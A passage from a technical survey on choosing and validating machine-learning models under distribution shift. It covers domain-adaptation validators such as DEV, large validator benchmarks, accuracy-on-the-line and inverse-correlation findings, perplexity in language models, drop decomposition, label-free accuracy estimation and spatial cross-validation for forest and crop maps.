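Another approach is to adapt a second model from the target back to the source. The developer labels the target inputs with the first model's predictions, uses those labels to adapt the second model, and checks it against the true source labels. This assumes that if the first model mislabels target inputs, the second model will make errors on the source. The assumption fails in the one-input example of Zhao and colleagues, where the first model labels every target input wrongly, but a second model adapted from those labels with the same mapping scores perfectly on the source.

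#### Deep embedded validation

Deep embedded validation (DEV), which You and colleagues introduced in 2019, applies weighted validation to learned representations. The developer holds out part of the source data. For each candidate model, a small network learns to distinguish the representations of source training inputs from those of target inputs, and its probabilities give a weight w for each held-out source point, by the same formula as for a classifier on the original inputs. The score is then

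mean(w·ℓ) + η·(mean(w) − 1), with η = −Cov(w·ℓ, w)/Var(w).

The second term is the same control variate that Kouw and colleagues used for weighted validation on the original inputs. The method is new in using representations instead. Adaptation brings source and target closer together, so the weights vary less and the score is less noisy.

The percentages in the table are the selected models' accuracies on the target data. The table shows a large benefit in a test by You and colleagues on VisDA, which has computer-generated images as the source and photographs as the target. Office-31 contains photographs of office objects from three sources.

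| How the developer selects the model | VisDA | Office-31 |
|---|---|---|
| Source error | 66.4% | 82.6% |
| Weighted validation on pretrained features | 54.7% | 83.7% |
| DEV without the control variate | 70.2% | – |
| DEV | 72.4% | 87.8% |
| Target labels | 72.6% | 88.2% |

DEV assumes that the source representations cover the target representations. You et al. expect this to hold once adaptation has made the representations compact. DEV also requires covariate shift to hold for the representations, meaning that source and target inputs with the same φ(x) have the same distribution of labels. Johansson et al. point out that covariate shift in the original inputs guarantees this only if φ is invertible.

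In the one-input example, DEV's score is close to zero even though the target error is 100%. The mapping gives source and target representations the same distribution, so every weight is close to 1 and the score is close to the source error, which is zero. The effective sample size doesn't reveal the problem, because nearly equal weights keep it close to the number of source points. A mapping that places inputs from the sparse region among common inputs therefore makes DEV's estimate look more precise.

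Poor overlap causes a different problem. DEV is algebraically equivalent to fitting a straight line to the weighted losses w·ℓ as a function of w and taking the line's value at w = 1. If the small network separates source from target easily, nearly all the held-out source points have weights close to zero, so the score depends on extending the line far beyond them. Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2022), in *Three New Validators and a Large-Scale Benchmark Ranking for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, found that DEV scores could become extremely large.

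Their remedy divides the weights by the largest weight and then shifts them so that they average exactly 1. The control-variate term becomes zero, and the score reduces to

mean(ℓ) + Cov(w, ℓ)/max(w).

Without the division by max(w), this would be the earlier formula for target risk. The remedy therefore keeps the score stable by removing most of the correction for the shift. In the two-region example, with known weights of up to 20, the score is 9.4% for the new model and 10.4% for the old one, so it selects the wrong model, as ordinary validation does.

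### What validators cost in accuracy

Two large benchmarks, from 2022 and 2023, measured how much accuracy developers lose by using a validator instead of target labels. Apart from small networks for recognizing digits, both used ResNet-50 image classifiers pretrained on ImageNet, so their figures describe the models and methods of that time.

#### One million checkpoints

Musgrave and colleagues tested ten adaptation algorithms on 31 source–target pairs from four image collections. For each algorithm and pair, they tried 100 random hyperparameter settings and saved 20 checkpoints (copies of the model at different stages of training) per run. For 19 of the pairs, they did this with each of two representations, which gave a million checkpoints in all. They then compared the scores from 35 variants of the validators with accuracy on the target labels.

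The study used a rank correlation that gives extra weight to checkpoints with high scores or high accuracy, because a developer keeps only the top-scoring one. On one pair, target entropy had an ordinary rank correlation of 0.85 with accuracy but a weighted one of 0.25. Models with accuracies from 40% to 70% had almost the same entropy, so the choice among the best-scoring models was close to random.

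For each algorithm, Musgrave and colleagues chose the validator with the highest weighted correlation, leaving out the digit pair as an outlier. Models selected with this validator were on average 1.7 to 6.3 percentage points less accurate than those selected with target labels. These figures understate the loss in practice, because finding the best validator for each algorithm required target labels, which a developer would not have.

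Source accuracy was the best validator for six of the ten algorithms, but it was still unreliable. On the 12 pairs from DomainNet126, a collection of photographs, paintings, sketches and clip art, it ranked the unadapted model first. Selecting DANN models with target labels would have raised average accuracy from 50.3% to 57.2%, but selecting by source accuracy lost all of that gain.

The best results came from a validator that Musgrave and colleagues call ClassAMI. It groups the representations into clusters, without using labels, and measures how well the clusters agree with the model's predictions. With the minimum class confusion (MCC) algorithm, it selected models with an average accuracy of 68.6%, 2.3 points below that of models selected with target labels. But agreement does not show that each cluster has the right label. If a mapping places a cluster of old specimens among source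 specimens of the wrong class, the predictions for that cluster can match it perfectly and all be wrong.

On the digit pair, ClassAMI did much worse. With one algorithm, the models it selected averaged 24.8% accuracy, compared with 57.6% without adaptation and 63.3% for the best models available.

#### Fifteen validators

In *Better Practices for Domain Adaptation*, Ericsson, Li and Hospedales (2023) compared 15 validators, not including DEV, on six algorithms and 21 source–target pairs. They tried ten hyperparameter settings for each algorithm on each pair, saving 20 checkpoints per run. Unlike much earlier work, they split the target data into separate sets for adaptation, validation and testing. The best validators did better on target inputs that the model had not used for adaptation.

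The table shows average target accuracy for a selection of validators. AMI and V-measure both score the agreement between clusters and predictions.

| Validator | Target accuracy | Loss compared with target labels (points) | Rank correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMI | 66.3% | 3.6 | 0.62 |
| V-measure | 66.3% | 3.6 | 0.65 |
| Source accuracy | 65.6% | 4.3 | 0.50 |
| Target entropy | 62.1% | 7.7 | 0.30 |
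| Soft neighbourhood density | 34.5% | 35.3 | −0.15 |

Selecting models with target labels gave 69.9% accuracy, while an unadapted model selected by source accuracy gave 63.5%. Adaptation could have gained 6.4 points, but selection with the best validators gained less than half of that. Selecting by target entropy gave slightly lower accuracy than not adapting at all. Only 15% to 48% of checkpoints, depending on the algorithm, beat the unadapted model, so a careless choice would usually have lowered accuracy.

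Soft neighbourhood density did far worse here than in the tests by Saito and colleagues, who reported that its choices were nearly optimal in 80% of cases. It was also consistently the worst validator in the tests by Musgrave and colleagues. One likely reason is the range of candidate models. Saito and colleagues varied the length of training and one main hyperparameter, which took four or five values close to its default. Musgrave and colleagues drew learning rates from 0.00001 to 0.1 and let the weight on the source loss fall to zero. Some of those settings probably produced collapsed models, which this validator ranks highest.

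#### Adapting without the source data

Ericsson and colleagues also tested source-free adaptation, in which the developer has a trained model but no longer has its source data. On Office-Home, a collection of photographs, clip art and other images of everyday objects, the unadapted model was 56.5% accurate. Selection by V-measure raised accuracy to 61.3%, compared with 64.9% for selection with target labels. Selection by target entropy lowered it to 35.0%, even though the unadapted model was among the candidates.

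Results were even less stable when the model had to adapt separately to each small batch of test images. On photographs with artificial corruptions such as noise and fog, one algorithm reached about 84% with most validators, up from 70.6% without adaptation. On Office-Home, selection with target labels raised the average only from 57.0% to 58.7%, and selection with the best validator lowered it to 37.4%. Keeping the unadapted model as a candidate did not prevent these losses, because the validators often ranked a model that adaptation had made worse above it.

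## How closely validation and test accuracy agree in experiments

Most developers train several models on source data and deploy the one with the highest validation accuracy, without adapting any of them to unlabelled target data. Researchers can use benchmarks to check how well this works, because benchmarks include the target labels that developers lack.

### Accuracy on the line

In the best-known experiments, models with higher validation accuracy usually had higher test accuracy too. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to large neural networks. For each pair of source and target, they plotted each model's accuracy on the target against its accuracy on held-out source data. They rescaled both accuracies with the probit function Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, which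 turns 50% into 0, 84% into 1 and 97.7% into 2. On most pairs, the points lay close to a rising straight line.

| Source | Target | Models | R² of the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs of ten kinds of object) | CIFAR-10.2, a new test set collected in a similar way | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | The test images with artificial fog | 790 | 0.990 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-V2, a new test set collected in a similar way | 219 | 0.996 |
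| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | The worst region in 2016–2018 | 162 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife cameras, pretrained models | Cameras in new places | 66 | 0.881 |
| Wildlife cameras, models trained from scratch | Cameras in new places | 63 | 0.536 |

Target accuracy was usually lower than source accuracy, so validation on source data usually overestimated it. But target accuracy rose with source accuracy along a line, and models on that line rank in the same order by either measure. On CIFAR-10, changing the hyperparameters, training time or amount of training data (from 1% to 80% of the full set) moved models along the line without shifting it.

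Miller and colleagues explain the line with a simple model. Two classes have centres at μ and −μ, and their inputs vary by σ in every direction. A linear classifier with weights θ is then right with probability Φ(θ·μ/(σ‖θ‖)). The shift multiplies μ by α, adds a displacement of length β in a random direction Δ, and multiplies σ by γ. Substituting these changes gives

Φ⁻¹(target accuracy) = (α/γ)·Φ⁻¹(source accuracy) + β(θ·Δ)/(γσ‖θ‖).

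With d inputs, a random direction is nearly at right angles to any weights that do not depend on it, so the last term is about 1/√d and all the classifiers lie close to one line. With a slope of 0.7, classifiers with source accuracies of 90% and 95% have target accuracies of about 81.5% and 87.5%, so both lose accuracy but their ranking stays the same.

The argument holds only if the shift is unrelated to the differences between the models. This condition can fail when the training data have a sparse region, because models with similar source scores may differ mainly in their predictions there.

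One experiment by Miller and colleagues fits this explanation. When they added noise of equal strength in every direction to the CIFAR-10 test images, R² was 0.44. When they gave the noise the same covariance as the images, R² rose to 0.93. Natural images vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others, so noise of equal strength in every direction pushes them into regions the training data barely cover. The matched noise mostly moves them along directions in which they already vary.

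A high R² does not guarantee that validation accuracy ranks two similar models correctly. Suppose the target accuracies of a pool of models have a standard deviation of 15 points. With an R² of 0.98, the models scatter around the line by 15 × √0.02 ≈ 2 points, and the difference between two of them is uncertain by about 3 points. Validation accuracy can then separate good models from poor ones, but it is little help in choosing between two that are half a point apart. Miller and colleagues compared models of very different quality, whereas a developer's last few candidates tend to have nearly equal scores.

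Pretraining can also change how test accuracy relates to validation accuracy. On the wildlife photographs, models pretrained on ImageNet followed a different trend from models trained from scratch. Miller and colleagues suggest that ImageNet contains more varied camera angles, which would help with cameras in new places. If so, pretraining exposes models to some of the variation missing from the wildlife training set, and validation images from the familiar cameras would understate its value.

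### When higher validation accuracy goes with lower target accuracy

The linear relationship between source and target accuracy disappeared on Camelyon17, a collection of breast-tissue images in which the target images come from a hospital that isn't in the source data. Miller and colleagues found that models with 95% source accuracy had target accuracies ranging from about 50%, which is no better than guessing, to 95%.

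Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found a trade-off between accuracy on source data (in-distribution, or ID) and accuracy on target data (out-of-distribution, or OOD). They took ten copies of a network that the dataset's creators had trained with different seeds. They retrained only the last layer of each copy, with ten seeds and for 1 to 10 epochs, which gave 1,000 classifiers. For nearly every copy, the classifiers with higher source accuracy had lower target accuracy.

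The source accuracies in this test covered only a narrow range. Teney and colleagues therefore trained another 24,000 classifiers with a penalty that pushes models trained together to rely on different features. In this larger set, target accuracy rose and then fell as source accuracy increased.

They argue that earlier studies missed such patterns because of the models those studies compared. When they plotted only the classifiers retrained for ten epochs, with all ten copies on one graph, the points formed a vertical band and the trade-off was no longer visible. The trade-off appeared among checkpoints of a single run, which are what a developer compares when deciding when to stop training.

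Teney and colleagues found inverse relations of varying strength between validation and target accuracy on four of five further datasets. One was Waterbirds, in which a classifier distinguishes waterbirds from landbirds against water or land backgrounds. Within a run, stopping at the epoch with the highest validation accuracy gave lower target accuracy than stopping at another epoch.

A linear example, a small version of the one that Teney and colleagues analyse, shows how target accuracy can rise and then fall. Let the output be y = x₁ + e, where the noise e has variance 1. A second feature is x₂ = y + u, where the noise u has variance 0.25 on the source and 4 on the target. A model that predicts (1 − b)·x₁ + b·x₂ has error (1 − b)·e − b·u, so its mean squared error is (1 − b)² + b²·Var(u).

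| Reliance on x₂ (b) | Source risk | Target risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.2 | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.31 | 1.25 |
| 0.8 | 0.20 | 2.60 |

A little reliance on x₂ lowers the risk on both distributions. Beyond b = 0.2, the source risk keeps falling while the target risk more than triples.

This example is a conditional shift, since the same pair of features implies a different y once x₂ becomes noisier. Sparse data can have the same effect without a conditional shift, as in the Waterbirds dataset. A photograph of a waterbird on land has the same label in the source and the target, but the source contains few such photographs. A model that relies on the background can misclassify most of these photographs and lose little validation accuracy.

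#### Noisy labels

Mislabelled training data can also reverse the relation. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) trained more than 400 networks on satellite images in which the geographic region partly predicted the label. They corrupted the training labels with probability 0.5. Among networks that fitted every corrupted label, higher source accuracy went with lower target accuracy. The relation was positive with clean labels, and weaker but still positive when the networks did not fit all the corrupted labels. The misleading correlation with region therefore did not reverse the ranking on its own. Experiments with coloured handwritten digits showed the same pattern as the share of wrong labels grew.

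To fit a wrong label, a network has to use something that distinguishes that example from its neighbours. Sanyal and colleagues argue that it uses nuisance features, which are unrelated to the true label. Each has a small effect, but a distribution shift can change many of them at once.

Suppose a linear classifier gives an example a score of 1, where any positive score is correct. It also gives a weight of 0.1 to each of K nuisance features. The shift changes each feature independently, by −0.3 on average with a standard deviation of 1. The score then changes by −0.03K on average, with a standard deviation of 0.1√K. If the changes are normally distributed, the classifier has about a 1% chance of getting the example wrong with 10 nuisance features, 76% with 50 and 98% with 100.

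Sanyal and colleagues prove a general lower bound on the probability of error that behaves similarly. The bound assumes that the shift opposes the learned weights on average, as it does here. In their linear simulations, more training data always raised source accuracy, but with noisy labels it lowered target accuracy. A larger sample contains more wrong labels, and fitting them makes the model use more nuisance features.

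The satellite experiment used a noise rate of one half, much higher than in most datasets, so it is weak evidence of how often this happens in practice. But it gives developers reason to be suspicious of a model that fits doubtful labels perfectly.

#### Subgroups inside a rising line

Average accuracy can rise while accuracy on a subgroup falls, on the target data as well as the source data. If each extra point of validation accuracy comes with a one-point gain on 95% of the target data and a three-point loss on the other 5%, overall target accuracy still rises by 0.8 points, and the models fall on a perfectly straight line when target accuracy is plotted against validation accuracy.

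Teney and colleagues cite a real case from Kaplun and others, who found a subset of CIFAR images on which accuracy falls as ordinary accuracy rises. The main CIFAR-10 test sets give some of the straightest lines in the table above, but those lines are not evidence about a target made up mainly of images like those in that subset. Teney and colleagues also cite a study by Liang and others of how accuracies in different subgroups vary together. The relation was curved, with a turning point between models whose accuracies rose together and models for which one accuracy rose as the other fell.

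### Language models

Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025), in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, examined whether a developer who cannot test on the real target can use a test set with some other shift instead. They studied natural language inference, in which a model judges whether one sentence follows from another. They fine-tuned two families of language models, OPT and OLMo2, on up to 128 examples from one dataset (SNLI or MNLI) and tested them on seven others.

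The table shows the average accuracy of the largest model in each family after fine-tuning on SNLI. Guessing would give 50%.

| Model | SNLI (source) | MNLI | SciTail | PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT, 30 billion parameters | 96.1% | 86.0% | 76.8% | 49.7% |
| OLMo2, 32 billion parameters | 98.0% | 84.1% | 60.7% | 69.6% |

OPT leads by 16 points on SciTail, and OLMo2 leads by 20 on PAWS. Ranking the two models by any single validation score therefore gives the wrong order for one of these targets. A developer who used SciTail to choose a model for PAWS would choose the wrong one.

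Better models tend to do better on every test set, so results on different test sets correlate even if they have nothing else in common. To remove the effect of source accuracy, Boglioni and colleagues tested each model repeatedly during fine-tuning and fitted a curve that predicts its accuracy on each target from its source accuracy. They then correlated the prediction errors between targets. A positive correlation means that checkpoints that do better than predicted on one target also tend to do better than predicted on the other.

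The study found no overall pattern. The same two targets could be positively correlated for one model and negatively correlated for another, and larger models were no more consistent. The study covers one task with three runs per setting, and some of the test data may have been in the models' pretraining data. Even so, its results don't support treating a gain on one shifted test set as a sign of gains on another.

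The choice of score also matters. Developers often compare language models by perplexity, which is low when a model assigns high probability to the correct output. In *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026) trained a small Transformer on strings of up to 16 bits to determine whether each contained an odd or even number of ones. They saved a checkpoint every 100 steps for 5,000 steps and measured each one's perplexity and accuracy on new strings of up to 16 bits and on strings of 128 bits.

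On the short strings, perplexity predicted accuracy well, with a correlation of −0.94 between log perplexity and accuracy. On the long strings, the correlation was positive, and the most accurate checkpoint had one of the worst perplexities. In each case, both scores came from the same test set. The experiment therefore shows that the two scores can disagree under a shift, even with labelled target data, but it does not test whether perplexity on short strings predicts accuracy on long ones.

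They disagree because perplexity also depends on confidence. If a model with accuracy a always gives probability c to the answer it chooses out of two, its log-perplexity is

−a·ln(c) − (1 − a)·ln(1 − c).

On a two-class task, a model with 70% accuracy and 70% confidence has an average log loss of 0.61. A model with 80% accuracy and 99% confidence has a higher loss, 0.93, because each confident mistake has a loss of 4.6. The second model would need 87% accuracy to match the first. During training, confidence and accuracy usually rise together on familiar inputs, but confidence can rise without accuracy on unfamiliar ones.

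Conversely, averaging can hide errors. Veličković and colleagues prove that if a Transformer with a common position encoding confidently copies some string however far it extends, then at every sufficiently large length it miscopies another string, different in one bit, with almost the same perplexity. If the model gives the correct value of that bit a probability of 1%, the mistake adds 4.6 to the total log loss but only 0.0046 to the average over 1,000 bits.

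### Dividing a drop in performance by cause

Thin coverage is only one of the causes in these examples. To divide a drop in performance into the three parts described earlier, *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* compares the source and the target on inputs that are common in both. Its shared distribution M has a density proportional to

p_S(x)·p_T(x) / (p_S(x) + p_T(x)),

which is small wherever either distribution is sparse. Write L_S(x) and L_T(x) for the model's expected loss at x under the source and target relations. The drop in performance is then the sum of three changes:

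R_T − R_S = (E_M[L_S] − E_S[L_S]) + E_M[L_T − L_S] + (E_T[L_T] − E_M[L_T]).

The first and third terms change the inputs, and the second changes the relation.

In the two-region example, the new concrete classifier has an error of 8% on young specimens and 45% on old ones. Old specimens make up 2% of the source and 40% of the target, so they make up 4.9% of the shared distribution. Suppose the target's builders also cure their concrete differently, which raises the model's error on young specimens to 12%.

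| Inputs | Relation | Error | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Source | 8.7% | |
| Shared | Source | 9.8% | +1.1 |
| Shared | Target | 13.6% | +3.8 |
| Target | Target | 25.2% | +11.6 |

Inputs that are much more common in the target than in the shared distribution account for 11.6 of the 16.5 points lost, so old specimens are the most useful data to collect. Recording the curing method as an input might recover the 3.8 points.

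The researchers estimate the shared averages with a classifier that separates source inputs from target inputs. When the sample sizes are equal, they weight each source loss by the probability that its input came from the target, and each target loss by the probability that its input came from the source. These weights cannot exceed 1 before normalisation, so they avoid the huge values that can ruin an importance-weighted score. However, the method needs some labelled target data.

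It also cannot fully distinguish a change in the relation between inputs and output from sparse coverage. If the new curing method also raised the error on old concrete, about 88% of the resulting loss would appear in the last row of the table, because the shared distribution contains so few old specimens.

Tests on American census data show how the division can guide a developer. The models predicted whether a person has a job.

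- One model learned only from people aged up to 25 and reached 66% accuracy on the general population. The method attributed most of the drop to inputs that were rare in training, and training on people of all ages raised accuracy to 73%.
- In another test, the training data included all ages but too many young people. More of the drop now came from inputs common to both distributions, and reweighting the existing data raised target accuracy from 69% to 80%.
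- A model trained in West Virginia without data on education fell from 70% accuracy at home to 61% in Maryland. The method attributed much of this drop to a changed relation. Adding education as an input raised accuracy in Maryland to 70%.

The same division helps explain why domain adaptation can fail to improve accuracy. On satellite images, the domain-adversarial network DANN lost less accuracy to changes in the representations than ordinary training did. But it lost more to changes in the relation between representation and label, as expected from Zhao and colleagues' theory, and its overall accuracy was no better.

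#### How much is due to coverage?

In *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, Liu, Wang and colleagues applied this division to tabular census and traffic data. They trained 22 algorithms with 200 hyperparameter settings each. The table gives the drop in accuracy for a well-tuned boosted-tree model, the share of that drop due to a changed relation, and the R² between source and target accuracy across all the models.

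| Prediction and shift | Drop (points) | Due to changed relation | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% | 0.19 |
| Change of address, Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% | 0.37 |
| Length of taxi rides, New York to Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% | 0.51 |
| Public health insurance, Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% | 0.38 |
| Severity of accidents, California to Oregon | 21.6 | 60% | 0.04 |
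| Public health insurance, New York, 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 | 13% | 0.75 |
| Income, mostly younger to mostly older Californians | 11.2 | 0% | 0.84 |

In the first row, the changed relation accounts for about 9.2 of the 10.3 points, and changed inputs account for the other 1.1. Liu and colleagues suspected that the data lacked a measure of English proficiency, which may affect income differently in Puerto Rico, where most people speak Spanish. Adding this measure cut the drop to 2.1 points, but it did not bring a significant improvement when the target was South Dakota.

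Accuracy dropped by more than 8 points in 169 pairs of source and target data. In 87% of these pairs, a change in the relation between the inputs and the outcome accounted for more than half of the drop, by the paper's detailed count (its introduction gives 80%). Liu and colleagues think such changes are common in tabular data because tables leave out many variables that affect the outcome. An image usually contains most of what determines its label, which may be one reason why the relationship between validation and test accuracy is closest to a straight line in image classification.

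In these data, thin coverage explains fewer than half of the large drops, and validation accuracy ranked models best when changed inputs were the main cause of the drop. But the last row of the table is a mild test of thin coverage. Older people made up 20% of a large source dataset and 80% of the target, so their density ratio was only 4. The R² of 0.84 there is not evidence that validation accuracy would still rank models well if the sparse region held 2% of the source or none of it. In the engineering benchmark of Lawal and colleagues, gains from tuning stopped carrying over to the test data only under the hard shift.

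### Predicting target accuracy without labels

Some methods estimate target accuracy directly from a model's outputs on unlabelled target inputs. Unlike most validators for adapted models, they are usually used to compare models trained only on source data. *ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested ten of these methods on 29 target datasets with 1,444 trained models, and calculated the rank correlation between predicted scores and true accuracies for each dataset.

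Three of the more successful methods work in quite different ways:

- Average thresholded confidence (ATC) finds the confidence level that the right share of source validation examples exceed, so that this share equals the model's accuracy. It then predicts target accuracy as the share of target inputs above the same level.
- The agreement method measures how often pairs of models give the same answer on the target. It relies on agreement between models following a line much as accuracy does.
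- Confidence optimal transport with thresholding (COTT) compares the labels that the model predicts on the target with the true labels in the source validation data. The further apart the two distributions are, the lower the predicted accuracy.

| Target | ATC | Agreement | COTT | Methods above 0.7, out of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 with artificial corruptions | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 9 |
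| Satellite images from later years | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.96 | 4 |
| Wildlife cameras in new places | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0 |
| Camelyon17 | 0.30 | −0.64 | 0.67 | 2 |
| Waterbirds on land | 0.22 | 0.47 | −0.88 | 1 |
| Blond men (CelebA) | 0.39 | 0.16 | −0.83 | 0 |
| Women with an illness (CheXpert, chest X-rays) | 0.05 | −0.53 | −0.85 | 1 |

The methods did best on artificial corruptions, which earlier studies had used most often to test them. On Camelyon17, where validation and test accuracy are not linearly related, the agreement method ranked models in roughly the reverse order of their test accuracy.

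The last three targets are subgroups on which models usually do worst, and they most closely resemble a sparse region. Most blond people in the CelebA training photographs are women, so a model can learn to treat being male as evidence against blond hair. It then misclassifies blond men with high confidence, which makes any method that takes confidence as a sign of accuracy unreliable. The CelebA test set has only 180 blond men, so the weak correlations there are uncertain. The failure does not occur in every subgroup, though. When Yu and colleagues divided a collection of photographs and drawings by class, with no misleading association like the one between sex and hair color, the average rank correlation for five methods was between 0.64 and 0.79 in every class.

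The strongly negative results for COTT probably come from its assumption that labels occur in the same proportions in the source and test data. Every image in the CelebA subgroup shows a blond man, while most people in the source are not blond. A perfect model would predict "blond" every time, which is as far as possible from the source's proportions. A model that wrongly classified most of these men as not blond would match those proportions better, so COTT would predict higher accuracy for it.

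## Validation sets built to resemble the intended use

Most examples held out at random have close neighbours in the training data, but a target input from a sparse region may have none. Developers can make validation more like the intended use by holding out whole regions instead, such as a block of a map, a family of materials, the latest months of data or all the patients of one hospital.

Suppose again that the strength of concrete is 12·ln(age) MPa, and that the source contains equal numbers of specimens aged 3, 7 and 28 days. With random folds, all three ages appear in the training data, and a straight line in age is off by at most 3.4 MPa. If the developer holds out every 28-day specimen and fits the line to the rest, the line predicts 77 MPa at 28 days, but the true strength is 40 MPa. A straight line in the logarithm of age predicts the 28-day strength correctly. The split by age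 therefore shows which model can extrapolate, at least from 7 days to 28.

### Forest maps in central Africa

*Spatial validation reveals poor predictive performance of large-scale ecological mapping models* (Ploton, Mortier and colleagues, 2020) compared random and regional splits on a map of forest biomass, the mass of trees above ground. The study combined more than 190,000 inventory plots into about 60,000 squares 1 km wide. The plots lay in dense clusters, with large unsampled areas between them. A random forest predicted the biomass of each square from 9 satellite variables and 27 environmental ones.

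With ten random folds, the model had an R² of 0.53 and a root-mean-square error of 56.5 tonnes per hectare. When the researchers grouped the squares into 44 regional clusters and held out one cluster at a time, R² fell to 0.14 and the error rose to 77.5 tonnes, little better than the 82 tonnes from predicting the training average everywhere.

Another test used single squares, after all training squares within a chosen radius had been removed. R² was 0.50 with no squares removed, about 0.15 with a radius of 50 km, and close to zero beyond 100 km. Biomass was correlated over distances of up to about 120 km, so a nearby training square provides much of the information needed to predict a test square's biomass.

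A second random forest, given only the coordinates of each square, did about as well at every radius. The satellite and environmental variables were distinctive enough to locate a square to within about 25 km. The first model probably used them as a proxy for location, which helps only near places where someone has measured the trees.

An unsuitable split can also lead developers to choose the wrong model. *The CAST package for training and assessment of spatial prediction models* (2024) points out that they use validation scores to tune models as well as to assess them.

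### The objection to spatial blocks

*Spatial cross-validation is not the right way to evaluate map accuracy* (Wadoux, Heuvelink and colleagues, 2021) replied that holding out whole regions can greatly underestimate a map's accuracy. That accuracy is an average over all the map's squares, including the many that lie close to a training point. Splits that keep validation points far from training points leave out these squares, which are easier to predict.

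They tested this on an existing biomass map of part of the Amazon basin, which they treated as the truth. They drew 500 training squares, fitted a random forest, and compared several estimates of its error with the true error over the whole map, repeating this 500 times for each of three sampling patterns. Random folds gave nearly unbiased estimates when the training squares were spread evenly or at random, but underestimated the error when the squares were clustered. Regional folds overestimated the error under all three patterns. Removing every training square within 350 km of a validation square was worse still, and greatly overestimated the error.

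A separate random sample from the whole map gave unbiased estimates with little variation. Validation points in such a sample can lie right next to training points without biasing the estimates, because they do so as often as other squares on the map. Wadoux and colleagues conclude that developers should collect a random sample whenever they can and should not use regional folds to estimate a map's accuracy.

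The disagreement is partly about what the score should describe. *Assessing the performance of spatial cross-validation approaches* (2023) distinguishes between judging a predictive model and judging a particular map, and says its findings in favour of spatial folds are unlikely to carry over to maps. Wadoux and colleagues find this distinction unclear, because Ploton and colleagues also reported the error of a map.

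The two sets of results are compatible once we account for how far from the inventory plots the model has to predict. In central Africa, the error is 56.5 tonnes per hectare for squares close to the plots and 77.5 for squares further away. If each kind made up half the map, the overall error would be √((56.5² + 77.5²)/2), or about 68 tonnes per hectare. Random folds would then underestimate the error, and regional folds would overestimate it.

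### Matching the distances

Nearest-neighbour distance matching chooses folds so that validation points are about as far from the training data as the points in actual use. Linnenbrink, Milà and colleagues (2024), in *kNNDM CV*, give a version for k folds:

1. Measure the distance from each place that needs a prediction to its nearest training point.
2. Measure the distance from each training point to its nearest other training point.
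3. Test whether the distances in step 2 are shorter than those in step 1. If they are not, use random folds and stop.
4. Otherwise, group the training points into q clusters by location. Repeat this for up to 100 values of q, from k to the number of training points.
5. For each q, merge the clusters into k folds, putting neighbouring clusters into different folds.
6. For each set of folds, measure the distance from every held-out point to the nearest training point outside its fold. Keep the folds whose distances best match those in step 1.

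A few large clusters give long distances between folds, and many small clusters give short ones. The method measures how closely these distances match the distances from prediction locations to their nearest training points. It uses the Wasserstein statistic W, the area between the two cumulative distributions. For two lists of equal length, W is the average absolute difference between the distances after sorting each list. Suppose four places that need predictions are 1, 4, 10 and 25 km from the nearest training point. Random folds with distances of 1, 1, 2 and 2 km give W = (0 + 3 + 8 + 23)/4 = 8.5 km. Folds with distances of 1, 5, 9 and 20 km give W = 1.75 km, so the method selects them over the random folds.

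Linnenbrink and colleagues tested the method on a simulated map of the Iberian Peninsula with 100 training points and five sampling patterns. It gave fairly reliable estimates of error under all five, while random folds failed for clustered samples and regional folds usually overestimated the error. Estimates were more accurate when W was lower, and W explained 60% to 73% of the variation in accuracy, depending on the measure of error. In a second test, on biomass across Europe, W explained only 28% of the variation, and the method underestimated the error for strongly clustered samples.

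The split that most closely matches the intended use, as measured by W, is not always the best choice. For strongly clustered samples on the simulated map, two folds gave the lowest W but overestimated the error, probably because each model was trained without a large part of the data. Four or six folds worked better.

In *Moving beyond spatial and random cross-validation in environmental modelling*, Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer (2026) repeated the Amazon experiment of Wadoux and colleagues with two more sampling patterns. One was moderately uneven, and in the other all the training points lay outside the mapped area. Distance matching gave reliable estimates under every pattern except the second of these, where all the cross-validation methods underestimated the error. Linnenbrink and colleagues agree with Wadoux and colleagues that only a random sample of the map gives an unbiased estimate,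 and they recommend distance matching for developers without one.

### When the right distance is not enough

Places can differ in ways that the distance between them does not capture. In *Crop Mapping Evaluation under Sampling Bias*, Zaytar, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) studied five European regions where official registers list the crop in every declared field, so they knew the true accuracy of each map. They simulated how field teams choose fields, such as favouring large ones or working mostly in one pilot area, and drew 1,000 labelled fields at a time.

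The table shows how much each method overestimated a score called macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives equal weight to the two crop classes. For each region, it uses the way of sampling that made random folds least accurate. The last row uses importance-weighted cross-validation, with weights estimated from satellite data.

| Method | Vaucluse | Goriška | Hérault | Bouches-du-Rhône | Osnabrück |
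|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random folds | 0.170 | 0.192 | 0.119 | 0.111 | 0.026 |
| Random 5 km blocks | 0.166 | 0.181 | 0.115 | 0.031 | 0.010 |
| Distance matching on the map | 0.158 | 0.186 | 0.118 | −0.035 | 0.024 |
| Distance matching on satellite data | 0.140 | 0.144 | 0.110 | −0.080 | −0.023 |
| Weighted folds | 0.067 | 0.058 | 0.010 | −0.032 | 0.004 |

In the first three regions, blocks and distance matching removed at most a quarter of the error. In Goriška and Hérault, the simulated teams favoured large fields. A small field can lie beside a large one, so moving the validation fields further away does not bring in more small fields. Weighting compensates by giving more influence to the few small fields in the sample. A doubly robust estimate with the same weights did about as well as weighted folds.

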